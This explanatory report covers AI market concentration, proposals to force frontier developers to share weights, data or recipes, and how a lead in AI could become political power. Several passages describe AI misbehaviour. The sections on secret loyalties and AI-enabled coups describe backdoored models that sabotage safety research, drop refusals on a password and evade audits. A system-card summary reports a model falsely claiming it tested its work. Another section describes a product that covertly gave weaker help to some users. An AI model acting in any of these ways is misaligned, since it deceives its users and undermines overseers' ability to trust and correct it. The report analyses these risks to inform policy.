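# AI monopoly, the spread of AI technology, and whether developers should be forced to share it

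## What frontier developers keep secret and what they could be made to share

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Only a few companies, known as frontier developers, can afford to train one. They sell almost anyone access to their models but keep most of what goes into them secret. Some researchers and politicians worry that this secrecy could give a handful of firms lasting dominance over markets or even governments.

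One possible remedy is a law that requires leading developers to share their technology. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the course of AI, has proposed Total Research Transparency, which would make nearly all frontier research public while keeping the models themselves under guard. A legislature could also require much less, such as making a leading developer sell competitors access to its models on the same terms as everyone else. These laws are very different, mostly in which part of an AI system developers would have to share.

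### How developers make and serve a model

*Untangling AI Openness*, by the law and engineering scholars Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, divides an AI system into components that its owner can open or close separately. They describe a model's life roughly as follows. In training, code running on specialised chips processes an enormous body of data and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what the model has learned. The developer combines the finished weights with the architecture (the layout of the calculations) and usually with a system prompt, a standing set of written instructions. When a customer types a question, safety filters check it and more chips run the model on it to produce an answer, which is nearly all the customer sees.

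A model is closed if outsiders can use it only through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. It is open-weight if anyone may download the weights. Developers can still withhold a lot about an open-weight model. Meta lets people download its Llama models, but Nobel and colleagues point out that it does not publish the training data or code, and that any company with more than 700 million monthly users needs a special licence. They say that releasing weights under a permissive licence is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be truly open.

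### What a recipient could do with each part

Suppose a court orders a leading developer to help a smaller rival, and the judge has to choose what the rival gets.

**Model weights** would help a rival the most and the soonest. With the weights, the code to run them and enough chips, the rival could offer the leader's model to its own customers within days, or train it further for a special purpose, without paying for the original training run. It would not learn how to build the next model, because the weights are produced by the training recipe but don't contain it. Publishing weights is also permanent. As Nobel and colleagues explain in discussing SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, once weights are public, the developer cannot patch the copies, enforce safeguards on them or stop harmful uses. Giving the weights to one rival is a little easier to reverse, since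 a contract could require deletion, but it is hard to prove that nobody kept a copy.

**Algorithmic secrets** are the unpublished methods, code and training recipes that make a model better or cheaper to train. A rival that learned them could keep improving its own models for several years, so they might be worth more than one set of weights. But it would need its own chips and data, and engineers good enough to make the recipe work, and some of the know-how may never have been written down. A rival can't unlearn a secret, but the secret loses value as newer methods replace it.

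**Training data** lets a recipient train its own model if it also has the code and computing power. Some data is already public, such as Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. The most valuable data is often what a developer has bought, cleaned or had experts write, and even fairly open developers keep it secret. Mistral, a French company, released the weights of its Mistral 7B model but declined to describe the training data, citing competition. A developer may also have no right to share its data, which may contain private information or other people's copyrighted work. Once a dataset has circulated, it is about as hard to recall as a set of weights.

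**Computing power** is different because two firms cannot use the same chip at the same moment, so the leader must give up or sell whatever the rival gets. A rival with code, data and staff could train and run models on rented chips. Even a well-funded rival may not be able to build a substitute quickly. Nobel and colleagues report that new data centres in some regions wait five to seven years to be connected to the electricity grid. A duty to rent out chips is easy to end, but the rival keeps any model it has already trained on them.

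**Paid access through an interface** reveals the least. A rival can build products on the leader's model with hardly any chips of its own, but it depends on the leader's prices and filters, and the leader can cut off access within hours. The rival can still copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers limit this by restricting what customers see. OpenAI, for example, has withheld the raw reasoning its models produce before answering.

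If an open-weight model runs only on a few privately owned clusters of chips, then in practice only the owners and those who can rent the clusters can use it. A court that ordered a developer to share its weights but not access to chips might therefore give a small rival very little.

### What counts as forced disclosure

Forced disclosure is a legal duty to share AI technology itself, rather than reports on its safety, with rivals, the public or the state. Anyone drafting such a duty must decide what the developer shares, who receives it and when.

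A duty to share can have very different effects depending on who receives the information. A developer might give the same training recipe to a regulator in confidence, to vetted researchers who sign a non-disclosure agreement, to named competitors under a compulsory licence (permission that an owner must grant, usually for a set fee), or to everyone. A confidential filing does nothing for competition unless the regulator acts on it. Publication helps every competitor, including foreign ones, as well as people with bad intentions, and it ends the recipe's legal protection as a trade secret.

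The timing of disclosure matters nearly as much. If a developer had to publish a model's weights on the day it went on sale, competitors would benefit a great deal and the developer would have hardly any time to earn back the cost of training. Rivals tend to match a leading model within months, so a duty to publish after three years would give them a model they had long since surpassed, though historians and safety researchers might still want it.

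Requiring developers to sell access is a borderline case of forced sharing, because rivals can use the technology but learn only what they can infer from its outputs.

### How safety reporting differs

Governments already require frontier developers to disclose a fair amount. California's SB 53 (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the template for many of these requirements. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The statute defines such risks by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also send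 the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.

The same statute also protects developers' technology. Developers may redact published documents to guard trade secrets if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Incident reports and summaries about internal use are exempt from California's public records law. The published framework must also cover how the developer keeps outsiders and its own staff from stealing unreleased weights. These filings would give a competitor no code, weights or training recipe, although the legislature listed competition among the things that transparency can advance.

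New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and these reports are also exempt from public records requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the maximum fines as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has passed a similar law. Ziosi and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the purpose of the Californian approach as generating evidence about AI risks to inform later policy, which is a different aim from helping competitors catch up.

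The EU AI Act goes a little further into how developers build their models. Makers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation ready for regulators and publish a summary of their training content. Makers of the most powerful ones must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. An earlier draft of Nobel and colleagues' *Unbundling AI Openness* (2026) notes that the Act eases duties for models whose weights, architecture and data-usage information are public. Developers can decline this incentive, and the Act does not offer it for models it classes as posing systemic risk, a category meant for frontier models.

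In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, proposed a framework that would make firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. ARI had set out a scheme of this kind in August in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). Under that scheme, developers would file quarterly figures with the federal government, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous research and the share of AI outputs that a person checks, and would report any material change within four business days. These filings would reveal more about a developer's technology than a safety framework does, and a rival would probably like to know how far a competitor has automated its laboratory. But the August scheme would keep the filings confidential, shield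 trade secrets from freedom of information requests and require public summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight.

Developers have been willing to accept reporting duties. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) called for mandatory safety frameworks and public test summaries, with redactions for sensitive information, and said that the leading laboratories already had similar practices. A firm that supports a rule it already follows gives up little, so its support is no sign that it would accept forced disclosure.

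### Three test cases

SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety report with each new frontier model, listing details such as its release date, the languages it handles and its intended uses. Large developers also include summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. A competitor might learn from the report which dangers the developer tested for, but could not use it to build or run anything, so the report falls outside the definition.

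The line between reporting and sharing technology is harder to draw when a law requires disclosures about training. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would make the largest developers publish certain information about how they train their models. Stating that a model was trained on licensed books and public web pages is reporting, but publishing the exact proportions of that data and the settings of the training run would be sharing technology. A workable test is whether a competent rival could use the document to build a better model or to run the one it describes.

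Requiring developers to lodge their weights with a regulator is forced disclosure, even if no competitor ever sees them. With enough chips and the right code, the state could run the model for its own purposes. A sealed deposit that officials may open only under a court order is milder than a working copy, but in both cases the developer has handed over the technology. Both also create a second place from which someone could steal the weights. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that federally funded research centres write security guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility.

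Access to test a model is easy to confuse with access to its weights. Nobel and colleagues write that OpenAI makes its weights accessible to the UK's AI Safety Institute under strict controls. However, the main document they cite is the institute's report on testing OpenAI's o1 model before release, and evaluators can do that sort of testing through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's machines.

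A law that ordered a developer to print its training recipe in a journal would force disclosure to the widest possible audience, and the disclosure could not be undone. The recipe would still be of little direct use to a reader without a data centre. If the developer printed it by choice, the recipe would spread just as far, but this would be ordinary diffusion (the spread of the ability to build or run advanced AI to more developers) rather than forced disclosure.

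### Who is at the frontier in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest publicly available models, and all three keep the weights of those models closed. A somewhat wider group of American firms signed the White House's September 2026 "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a voluntary pact on audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Nvidia signed, although its main business is selling the chips that most of the others train on.

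The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the best closed models by some months. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025 on terms that let anyone modify it, sell it or distill it into other models.

"Open" and "closed" describe models better than they describe companies. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025 but kept its flagship closed, and xAI published the weights of an early Grok model in 2024. Meta built much of its reputation in AI on its open-weight Llama models, yet its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that it would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Developers also run unreleased models internally, so a list of products on sale understates what the leading firms have. ARI cites evidence that such models can reach dangerous levels of capability before the public has access to them.

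## How a lead in AI could become political power

People who warn about an AI monopoly can mean different things. One company might make most of the sales, or it might have a far better model than anyone else. Or the people in charge of it might be able to impose their will on others who have no effective way to refuse or remove them, which is known as concentration of power. These can occur together or separately, and a law that deals with one may do nothing about the others.

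### Measuring sales, capability and power

Competition authorities measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of sales. If four firms have 45, 35, 10 and 10 per cent, the index is 2,025 + 1,225 + 100 + 100 = 3,450. Ten equal firms give 1,000, and a single seller gives 10,000. Squaring gives big firms more weight, so the firm with 45 per cent of sales contributes 59 per cent of the 3,450. Under the US government's 2023 Merger Guidelines, a market above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated. Officials presume that a merger harms competition if it leaves the index above that level and raises it by more than 100 points.

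The figures for AI are rough. AInauten's *Anthropic, OpenAI blow past Starbucks, McDonald's amid AI boom* puts the two firms' combined revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at about $120 billion in July 2026, with Anthropic accounting for roughly 60 per cent. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) also puts Anthropic ahead. If those two firms were the whole market, the index would be about 5,200. But Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* cites an estimate of $175 billion for the entire generative AI industry in June. Using that total, the two firms would contribute roughly 2,400 to the index, and other firms would add to that.

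Even that may be too high. Epoch AI notes that when customers buy through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share. Reducing Anthropic's figure by a third would bring the two firms' contribution down to about 1,500. A regulator would also have to decide whether chatbots, coding tools and access for software developers are one market or several. The market is probably highly concentrated by the American standard, but the number depends a lot on how one counts revenue and defines the market.

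People usually express a lead in capability as a lag, the time it takes someone else to reach the same level, which is also hard to measure. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments* reports that DeepSeek's own tests put it close to American systems that were about two months old.

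There is no standard measure of power over people. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, suggests looking at how much people depend on a provider. On this account, the danger to their rights is greatest when a service matters to economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get them reviewed.

### Where the three come apart

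Suppose a firm takes 70 per cent of all revenue and its rivals are three months behind. Its share alone puts the index at 4,900 or more. But if it doubled its prices or cut off customers whose politics it disliked, those customers could switch to a rival's product about as good as the one the firm sold three months earlier. Marciniak points out that switching is harder for a customer that has built its data, security and staff skills around one supplier, and economies of scale may also help the leader keep its share. The firm could therefore probably overcharge a bit, and it would have plenty of money for lobbyists, but it would still be far from having the power to govern.

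Five firms with equal sales and equally good models would score 2,000 on the concentration index, barely over the American threshold, and none would have a lead. But if all five bought their chips from the same supplier, that supplier (or a government that can give it orders) could decide which of them gets to train the next model. Customers might not realise that all five products depended on one company. A firm that was cut off would not feel the full effect for a while, because the chips it already had would keep working.

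Finally, a firm that sells nothing could have an unreleased model a year ahead of everyone else's. The firm would add zero to the index, and an authority that watched only sales would miss its lead. Smaller gaps between unreleased and public models are probably normal. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Kokotajlo guessed that three to nine months typically pass between a frontier capability first existing and the public hearing about it. Kokotajlo expects developers to keep secret for longer any artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means a system at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task.

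A year's lead would help the firm find software flaws, trade on financial markets or build its next model. But the lead wouldn't by itself give the firm command of an army or the power to collect taxes, so the claim that a secret lead would bring power over people needs further argument.

### The argument from a lead to power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar set out the best-known version of that argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They describe three ways AI could help a small group seize control of a state. Leaders could replace human staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could train hidden loyalties into models that other people rely on. And a few people could have exclusive access to AI abilities useful in a coup, such as hacking, weapons design and strategy.

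As a chain of premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI replaces the people whose cooperation rulers and firms now need.
2. Whoever controls the models controls that labour.
3. This control can be hidden from others, or exclusive to a few.
4. Existing checks would respond too late.

If all four premises hold, a small group with a large enough lead could take power and keep it. If each premise had an even chance and was independent of the others, the odds of all four would be about 6 per cent. With the same even chances, the odds should be higher, because very fast progress in AI would make several of the premises more likely at once.

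### Replacing the people who could refuse

Rulers have always needed a lot of help. A general who wants to overthrow a government needs soldiers who will follow the order, and a president who wants to ignore a court needs officials who will go along. Any of them can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. Other large projects need many people too. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, cites the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which needs 1.5 million. The leaders of an organisation staffed by copies of an AI model would have far fewer people to persuade.

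The same worry has an economic version. Governments have a selfish reason to keep their citizens healthy and reasonably content, since healthy, content people work, pay taxes and are less likely to rebel. 80,000 Hours argues that this reason would weaken if AI companies paid most of the taxes. Elections might continue, but governments would depend less on voters.

One objection is that AI can't yet do all this work. Anthropic said in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers, especially the senior ones. In one example, the model said it had tested a piece of work from end to end when it hadn't. This is decent evidence about one model in June 2026, from people who had used it heavily, but the finding will not hold for long if models keep improving. Anthropic said at the time that more capable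 models would arrive within months.

Forecasts for full automation vary widely. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance of AI being able to do all human tasks by 2047, and the same chance of it automating all occupations by 2116. The premise requires much less than either. In several past coups, a few battalions took power by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene, so a plotter might need to replace only a modest number of people, if they were the right ones. Armed force is harder to replace, because a model in a data centre can't occupy a parliament. This part of the argument depends on how far armies hand over weapons and command to AI.

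### Who would control the labour

A company that has a model's weights can run as many copies as its chips allow and train them to follow its instructions. It doesn't have to recruit or persuade them. A lead in AI capability could therefore be worth more than a lead in an ordinary product, because the leader would have a better workforce as well as a better product.

But a developer that sells access to its models is also selling their labour. A bank that rents a thousand copies uses them for its own purposes, and its competitors do the same with theirs. 80,000 Hours accepts that strong commercial competition could spread good models widely and even narrow the differences between people's abilities. The premise is much more convincing for models that a developer keeps for itself, or for a future where it keeps most of its chips for its own use.

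Developers might also fail to control the AI systems they build. Kokotajlo thinks a secret project would most likely produce superhuman systems that pursue the wrong goals while the people in charge believe everything is fine. In that case, neither the company's leaders nor the public would rule.

### Hidden loyalties and exclusive access

A model has a secret loyalty if someone deliberately trained it to advance a particular party's interests without telling the people who use or inspect it. That party, which researchers call the principal, could be a foreign state, a head of government or an executive at the company that made the model.

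Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, expects that an attacker would get an automated AI researcher to train the secret loyalty into a model, so no human colleague would have to help. The loyalty would have to survive later rounds of training. One version would act only when the model was doing AI safety research, sabotaging the work and passing the loyalty on to the next model. Another would make the model drop all its usual refusals when somebody typed a password. To cause a catastrophe, a model would need the loyalty, the ability to conceal it, and enough skill and access to do damage. Banerjee thinks all three are likely to be in place within a few years.

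*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) reports that developers can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models, and that these escape audits that look only at a model's answers. It also mentions a publicly released frontier model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This second example is weaker evidence because the definition in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* requires that someone caused the loyalty on purpose, and the model's habit could have arisen by accident.

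Banerjee also makes the main case against alarm, arguing that secret loyalties should be easier to defend against than bad goals that models develop by themselves. Installing a loyalty may leave traces in the records of what staff asked AI systems to do, and defenders can search those records without checking everything the models produce. Models from different companies are unlikely to share a loyalty, so one company's model can check another's. Few people or states could plausibly be the one a model secretly serves, and defenders need to catch each of them only once.

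Most of these advantages depend on someone honest being in charge of the records. Banerjee worries most about company leaders and states, and senior executives can get around their own company's monitoring. Checking one company's model with another's also requires a second model good enough for the job, which might not exist if one developer were a year ahead.

Exclusive access doesn't require deception. In June 2026 Anthropic openly released one underlying model in two forms. The public got Fable 5, which had extra safeguards. A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, chosen in collaboration with the US government, got Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards lifted and what Anthropic called the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model. Anthropic said it restricted access because the same skills would make cyberattacks easier and cheaper. That is a good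 reason, but a private company, in consultation with one government, still chose who could use a powerful offensive tool. Davidson and colleagues would prefer that several independent bodies share such capabilities. The exclusivity lasts only until a rival builds something similar.

### Whether anyone would stop it in time

Elections happen every few years, and big court cases can take as long. Kokotajlo expects only a few dozen people to be responsible for checking whether the first AGI systems can be trusted, with company leaders and a few White House officials making the decisions. He thinks even people with bad intentions would want the president to know about the project, because a president who first heard of it from a whistleblower might shut it down, while one who was already involved would probably treat the whistleblower as a traitor.

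Power might also shift without any single event that people could resist. In a made-up scenario from 80,000 Hours, an AI company gets three of the nine seats on a government council that oversees American AI. Within a few years, its systems are drafting and evaluating most of the council's proposals, and economic models produced for the council help defeat an attempt to block the company's merger with a rival. The executives could seize control openly but don't need to.

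However, many powerful people would lose out if a lead in AI became political power, and they would fight to keep what they have, according to 80,000 Hours. It adds that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Runaway progress in AI may never happen, or may stop early enough for others to catch up. Governments also still have armies and the power to regulate. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, held bilateral meetings with national leaders at the G7 summit in France in June 2026, with the kind of protocol normally reserved for states. That is a lot of influence for a businessman, but it doesn't give him control over any of those governments.

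This objection works better against a company acting alone than against a company and a head of government acting together. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Conflict of interest* points out that in the United States, the only agencies able to check models for secret loyalties belong to the executive branch. The executive also has enormous leverage over the companies. One reader replied to Kokotajlo that if developers told the president everything, the power would end up with the president. A check by a legislature, a court or a rival company would avoid that problem, but only if one of them found out what was happening.

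### Anthropic's restriction on Claude Fable 5

A much smaller exercise of private control came with the launch of Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. According to the original system card, excerpted in Willison (2026), the model would deliberately give weaker help to users who wanted assistance with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. These users would not be able to see that the help had been weakened. The model's other new safeguards, such as those on cybersecurity and biology, openly passed requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

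*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that the hidden restriction would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. In the system card, the company said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that enforcing the ban would avoid helping those most willing to break it.

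The policy drew furious criticism, partly from people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Goldman quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling it "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it gave much more weight to the claim that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would widen its lead by using its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, complained that the model could get worse at the AI part of research on cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

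Anthropic apologised within about a day and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". In a further statement, which appears in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), it explained that it had hidden the safeguard because users can probe a visible one for weaknesses, so a robust version takes longer to build. A hidden one could be narrower, flag fewer innocent requests and be ready sooner. Under the revised policy, a flagged request in Anthropic's apps goes to Opus 4.8 with a notice to the user, and developers who send one through the API get a refusal with a reason.

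The restriction itself stayed in place. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop the whole category of refusals. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), called the secrecy a serious mistake but thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons not to help others build frontier models, including competitive ones.

The episode bears on two of the premises. It shows that a company can weaken a commercial product for selected users without telling them, and outsiders might have taken a long time to notice a change affecting 0.03 per cent of traffic. It also shows that public pressure can work within days. But the critics knew what to object to because Anthropic had disclosed it, and people planning to seize power would presumably keep such a change secret.

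In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski argues that Anthropic's mistake was to assume the decision was its to make, and that the disclosure was irrelevant. Businesses refuse to help their competitors all the time, and usually nobody minds, because the competitors can go elsewhere. Most of the researchers Fable 5 refused to help could still use Opus 4.8, other companies' models or open-weight models, even if Fable 5 was better. If Anthropic had been a year ahead of everyone, the same line in its terms of service would have largely determined who could do frontier research at all.

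## Whether the AI market tends towards monopoly

The researchers whom Anthropic's Fable 5 would not help could take their work to another company's model. They would lose that option if AI became a natural monopoly, a market that ends up with one seller even when nobody breaks the law. Some legal scholars think AI has the qualities to become one, and others think the main conditions are missing.

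### One firm or two

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply everything buyers want at a lower total cost than two or more firms could, however they divide the production. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, then C(Q) must be less than C(Q1) + C(Q2) for every way of splitting Q into Q1 and Q2, and likewise for splits among three or more firms. Economists call such costs subadditive. The condition only has to hold for quantities that buyers might want.

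When a market tends towards monopoly, the usual cause is a high fixed cost combined with a low running cost. For example, a developer might spend $5 billion on training a model and then 10 cents on each task the model does. If customers want 10 billion tasks, one firm spends $6 billion in all, or 60 cents a task. Two firms with half the market each would spend $11 billion between them, or $1.10 a task. If customers want 1,000 billion tasks, the average cost is 10.5 cents with one firm and 11 cents with two.

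One firm can serve either market more cheaply than two, because a second firm means a second training run. But the extra $5 billion adds 83 per cent to the total cost in the small market and less than 5 per cent in the large one. In the small market, two firms selling the same thing would undercut each other until the price was close to 10 cents. Neither would recover its $5 billion, and one would probably give up. In the large market, each firm could recover its $5 billion by charging only a cent more than it costs to serve a task, and a slightly better product might be enough to let it do that.

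So we can learn little from a training cost in billions until we know how big the market is. Growth in the market helps competition only if training costs grow more slowly. If a training run cost $500 billion by the time customers wanted 1,000 billion tasks, the average costs per task would be back at 60 cents and $1.10.

The example also assumes that a firm can serve any number of tasks at 10 cents each, but data centres, like factories, fill up. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses the example of a factory that makes ping pong balls. Once it is full, a second firm may be able to build the next factory more cheaply than the first firm could.

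### Why some scholars expect a monopoly

In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), the legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued that the market tends towards monopoly. Training costs much more than answering a query, so the average computing cost per query should fall as the number of queries rises. Narechania also thought the first application in a market would get data from real customers before its competitors and use it to improve.

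Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, divided the AI supply chain into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. The application layer seemed to be booming, but most of its products depended on a small group of large companies in the lower layers. They thought this structure was already stable enough to regulate, even though the technology was changing fast. They preferred rules set in advance, such as those that govern utilities, because they thought antitrust lawsuits would deal with one firm's conduct at a time and take years, during which the companies would entrench themselves.

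They also disputed the idea that regulation would slow innovation, since a company that controls a lower layer can shut out people with new ideas for applications. Even bias and poor privacy might partly result from a lack of competition, because users who dislike a product have few alternatives.

In a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND, *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk examined whether that market is a natural monopoly. Goldstein and Salib count the report among the analyses written too early to consider reasoning models and DeepSeek's cheap, capable models, and they think those two developments change the answer.

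### The cost of training

Goldstein and Salib begin by comparing training costs with the size of the market. GPT-4 cost OpenAI over $100 million to train, and outside guesses for GPT-5 are around $1 billion. They put the cost of running the models for ChatGPT's users at perhaps $5 billion, and expected OpenAI's 2025 revenue to exceed $13 billion. On those figures, a second firm that repeated the training run would add about 17 per cent to the cost of serving the market. That is wasteful, but many industries with several competitors waste more.

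Some of Narechania and Sitaraman's figures also suggest that AI is expensive to run. Meta used about $25 million worth of chips to train an early Llama model, while one estimate put the cost of answering all of Google's searches with AI at $80 billion. If running costs are that large, AI is less like ordinary software, which costs almost nothing to copy.

But a developer's fixed costs include more than a single training run. The developer also pays for experiments, failed runs and researchers, and has to pay most of these costs again for the next model. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier developers lose money, and they attribute the losses mainly to research and growth. If the true fixed cost were $5 billion rather than $1 billion, a second firm would add 50 per cent to the bill.

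Their stronger argument is that a rival doesn't have to match the leader's spending. Capability follows a power law in computing power, so each further improvement takes many times more of it. If a model's error rate is inversely proportional to the tenth root of the computing power used to train it, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much computing power, while a rival that uses a tenth as much as the leader has an error rate only 26 per cent higher. Better methods also reduce the cost of reaching any given level of capability. Goldstein and Salib cite an Epoch AI estimate that this cost halves every eight months, so a $5 billion model would cost about $625 million to match after two years.

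DeepSeek is their main example. Its V3 model, released in late 2024, performed much better than GPT-4 and cost just over $5 million to train. Critics objected that this figure left out the cost of the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib reply that the published figure for GPT-4 leaves out research too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work at about the same price. They compare this to a railway boom in which the cost of laying track halved every eight months, so that the first company to build a line would soon face competitors who had paid a fraction of the price.

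This is good evidence that old capabilities become cheap, but weaker evidence about the newest ones. Goldstein and Salib accept that a leader could charge monopoly prices for whatever only its model can do. Last year's model may be fine for a company drafting routine emails, but a drug company, or a bank looking for software flaws, might pay a great deal for the best one. The argument also depends on rivals being able to find or copy the methods that make training cheaper, which would be harder if leading developers kept their secrets better.

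### Data from users

A popular product collects more data about what its users want, which could improve the product and attract more users. If this loop were strong enough, a small early lead would grow by itself. One model might then serve everyone better than two could, regardless of training costs.

Goldstein and Salib answer that developers now improve their models mostly by other means. Until late 2024 developers relied on training models with ever more human-written text. Since then the main method has been reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a hard problem many times and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. This requires suitable problems, virtual environments to practise in and a reliable way to score the results. Goldstein and Salib think user data hardly matters for any of these, and that too much of it may even do harm. In 2025 a version of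 OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively flattering, which they take as a sign that training on what users like can make a model less useful.

They allow for one exception. A model learning to do an electrician's job might have to watch through a camera and tell a person what to do, so it would need data from real work. Even then, the developer might have to pay people to take part instead of collecting the data from customers for free.

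The exception may become important as developers train models for jobs where answers are hard to check. Large firms also still have an advantage with practice environments, because a developer pays for them once however many customers it has. But a newcomer with enough money can build or buy environments without first finding a hundred million users, so this barrier is much easier to overcome than the one Narechania described.

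### Network effects

A product has network effects if it becomes more valuable to each user as others join. People use Facebook because other people do. A group of n users can form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the group roughly quadruples the possible connections. But a chatbot drafts a letter about equally well whether it has a thousand users or a billion.

AI could have a less direct network effect. Software makers may build for the most popular model, and customers may then choose that model because more software works with it. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj report in *Old Moats for New Models* that OpenAI had more than 2 million developers using its interface by November 2023. They expected newcomers to end up building applications on the incumbents' models, much as app makers depend on the companies that control smartphones.

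Even strong network effects don't always produce a monopoly. MySpace collapsed quickly once Facebook arrived, and YouTube, TikTok and Pinterest all coexist with Facebook. Goldstein and Salib add that AI models differ in ways people care about. Someone who prefers Claude for programming and ChatGPT for mathematics may pay for both, and a single supplier would struggle to please everyone.

### Switching costs

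Lock-in is more plausible for businesses that have built their systems and staff skills around one supplier. Some of what they have learned about its model, and some of the instructions and tests they wrote for it, will be useless if they switch.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, use a formal model to examine how a developer might take advantage of this. In it, an incumbent developer sells access to its technology to a deployer, which adapts it into a product for the public. A second developer enters later with a rival AI model. At the start, the incumbent sets its licence fee and decides how open to be, meaning the extent to which it provides information, tools and rights that make adaptation easier.

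The deployer gets better at adapting the incumbent's model as people use the product, which gives it a reason to stay with the incumbent. The incumbent's openness encourages the deployer to invest more at first. But some of what the incumbent publishes will also help the deployer adapt the rival's model, which makes it easier to switch.

The incumbent's best strategy depends on how much the deployer learns from experience:

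- If it learns little, the incumbent is fully open and charges a high fee, knowing that the deployer will leave. Xu and colleagues call this Harvest.
- If it learns more, the incumbent keeps the fee high but becomes less open, to make leaving harder. This is Defend.
- If it learns a great deal, the incumbent charges a low fee and becomes more open again, though not fully. The deployer then gains so much experience that it stays. This is Dominate.

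A law requiring full openness can backfire when the incumbent would otherwise have charged a low fee. Suppose the incumbent could earn $4 million this year at a high fee or $1 million at a low one, and the low fee would bring in another $5 million next year by keeping the deployer as a customer. It would choose the low fee. But if the law makes the rival's model so easy to adopt that the deployer will leave anyway, the incumbent earns more by charging the high fee. The deployer then pays more and may invest less in its product this year, despite the extra openness. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap when the loss is greater than the later gain from making the rival's model easier to adapt. The trap can disappear if the deployer can apply its experience to the new model.

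These results are for a hypothetical market with one deployer and two developers, where the quality of the underlying models never changes. In practice, new models come out every few months, and a much better one may be worth the trouble of switching. Some deployers also avoid relying on one supplier. Xu and colleagues mention Cursor, a coding tool that combines models from several developers. Still, anyone drafting a duty to share should expect developers to change their prices in response.

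### Chips, cloud computing and distribution

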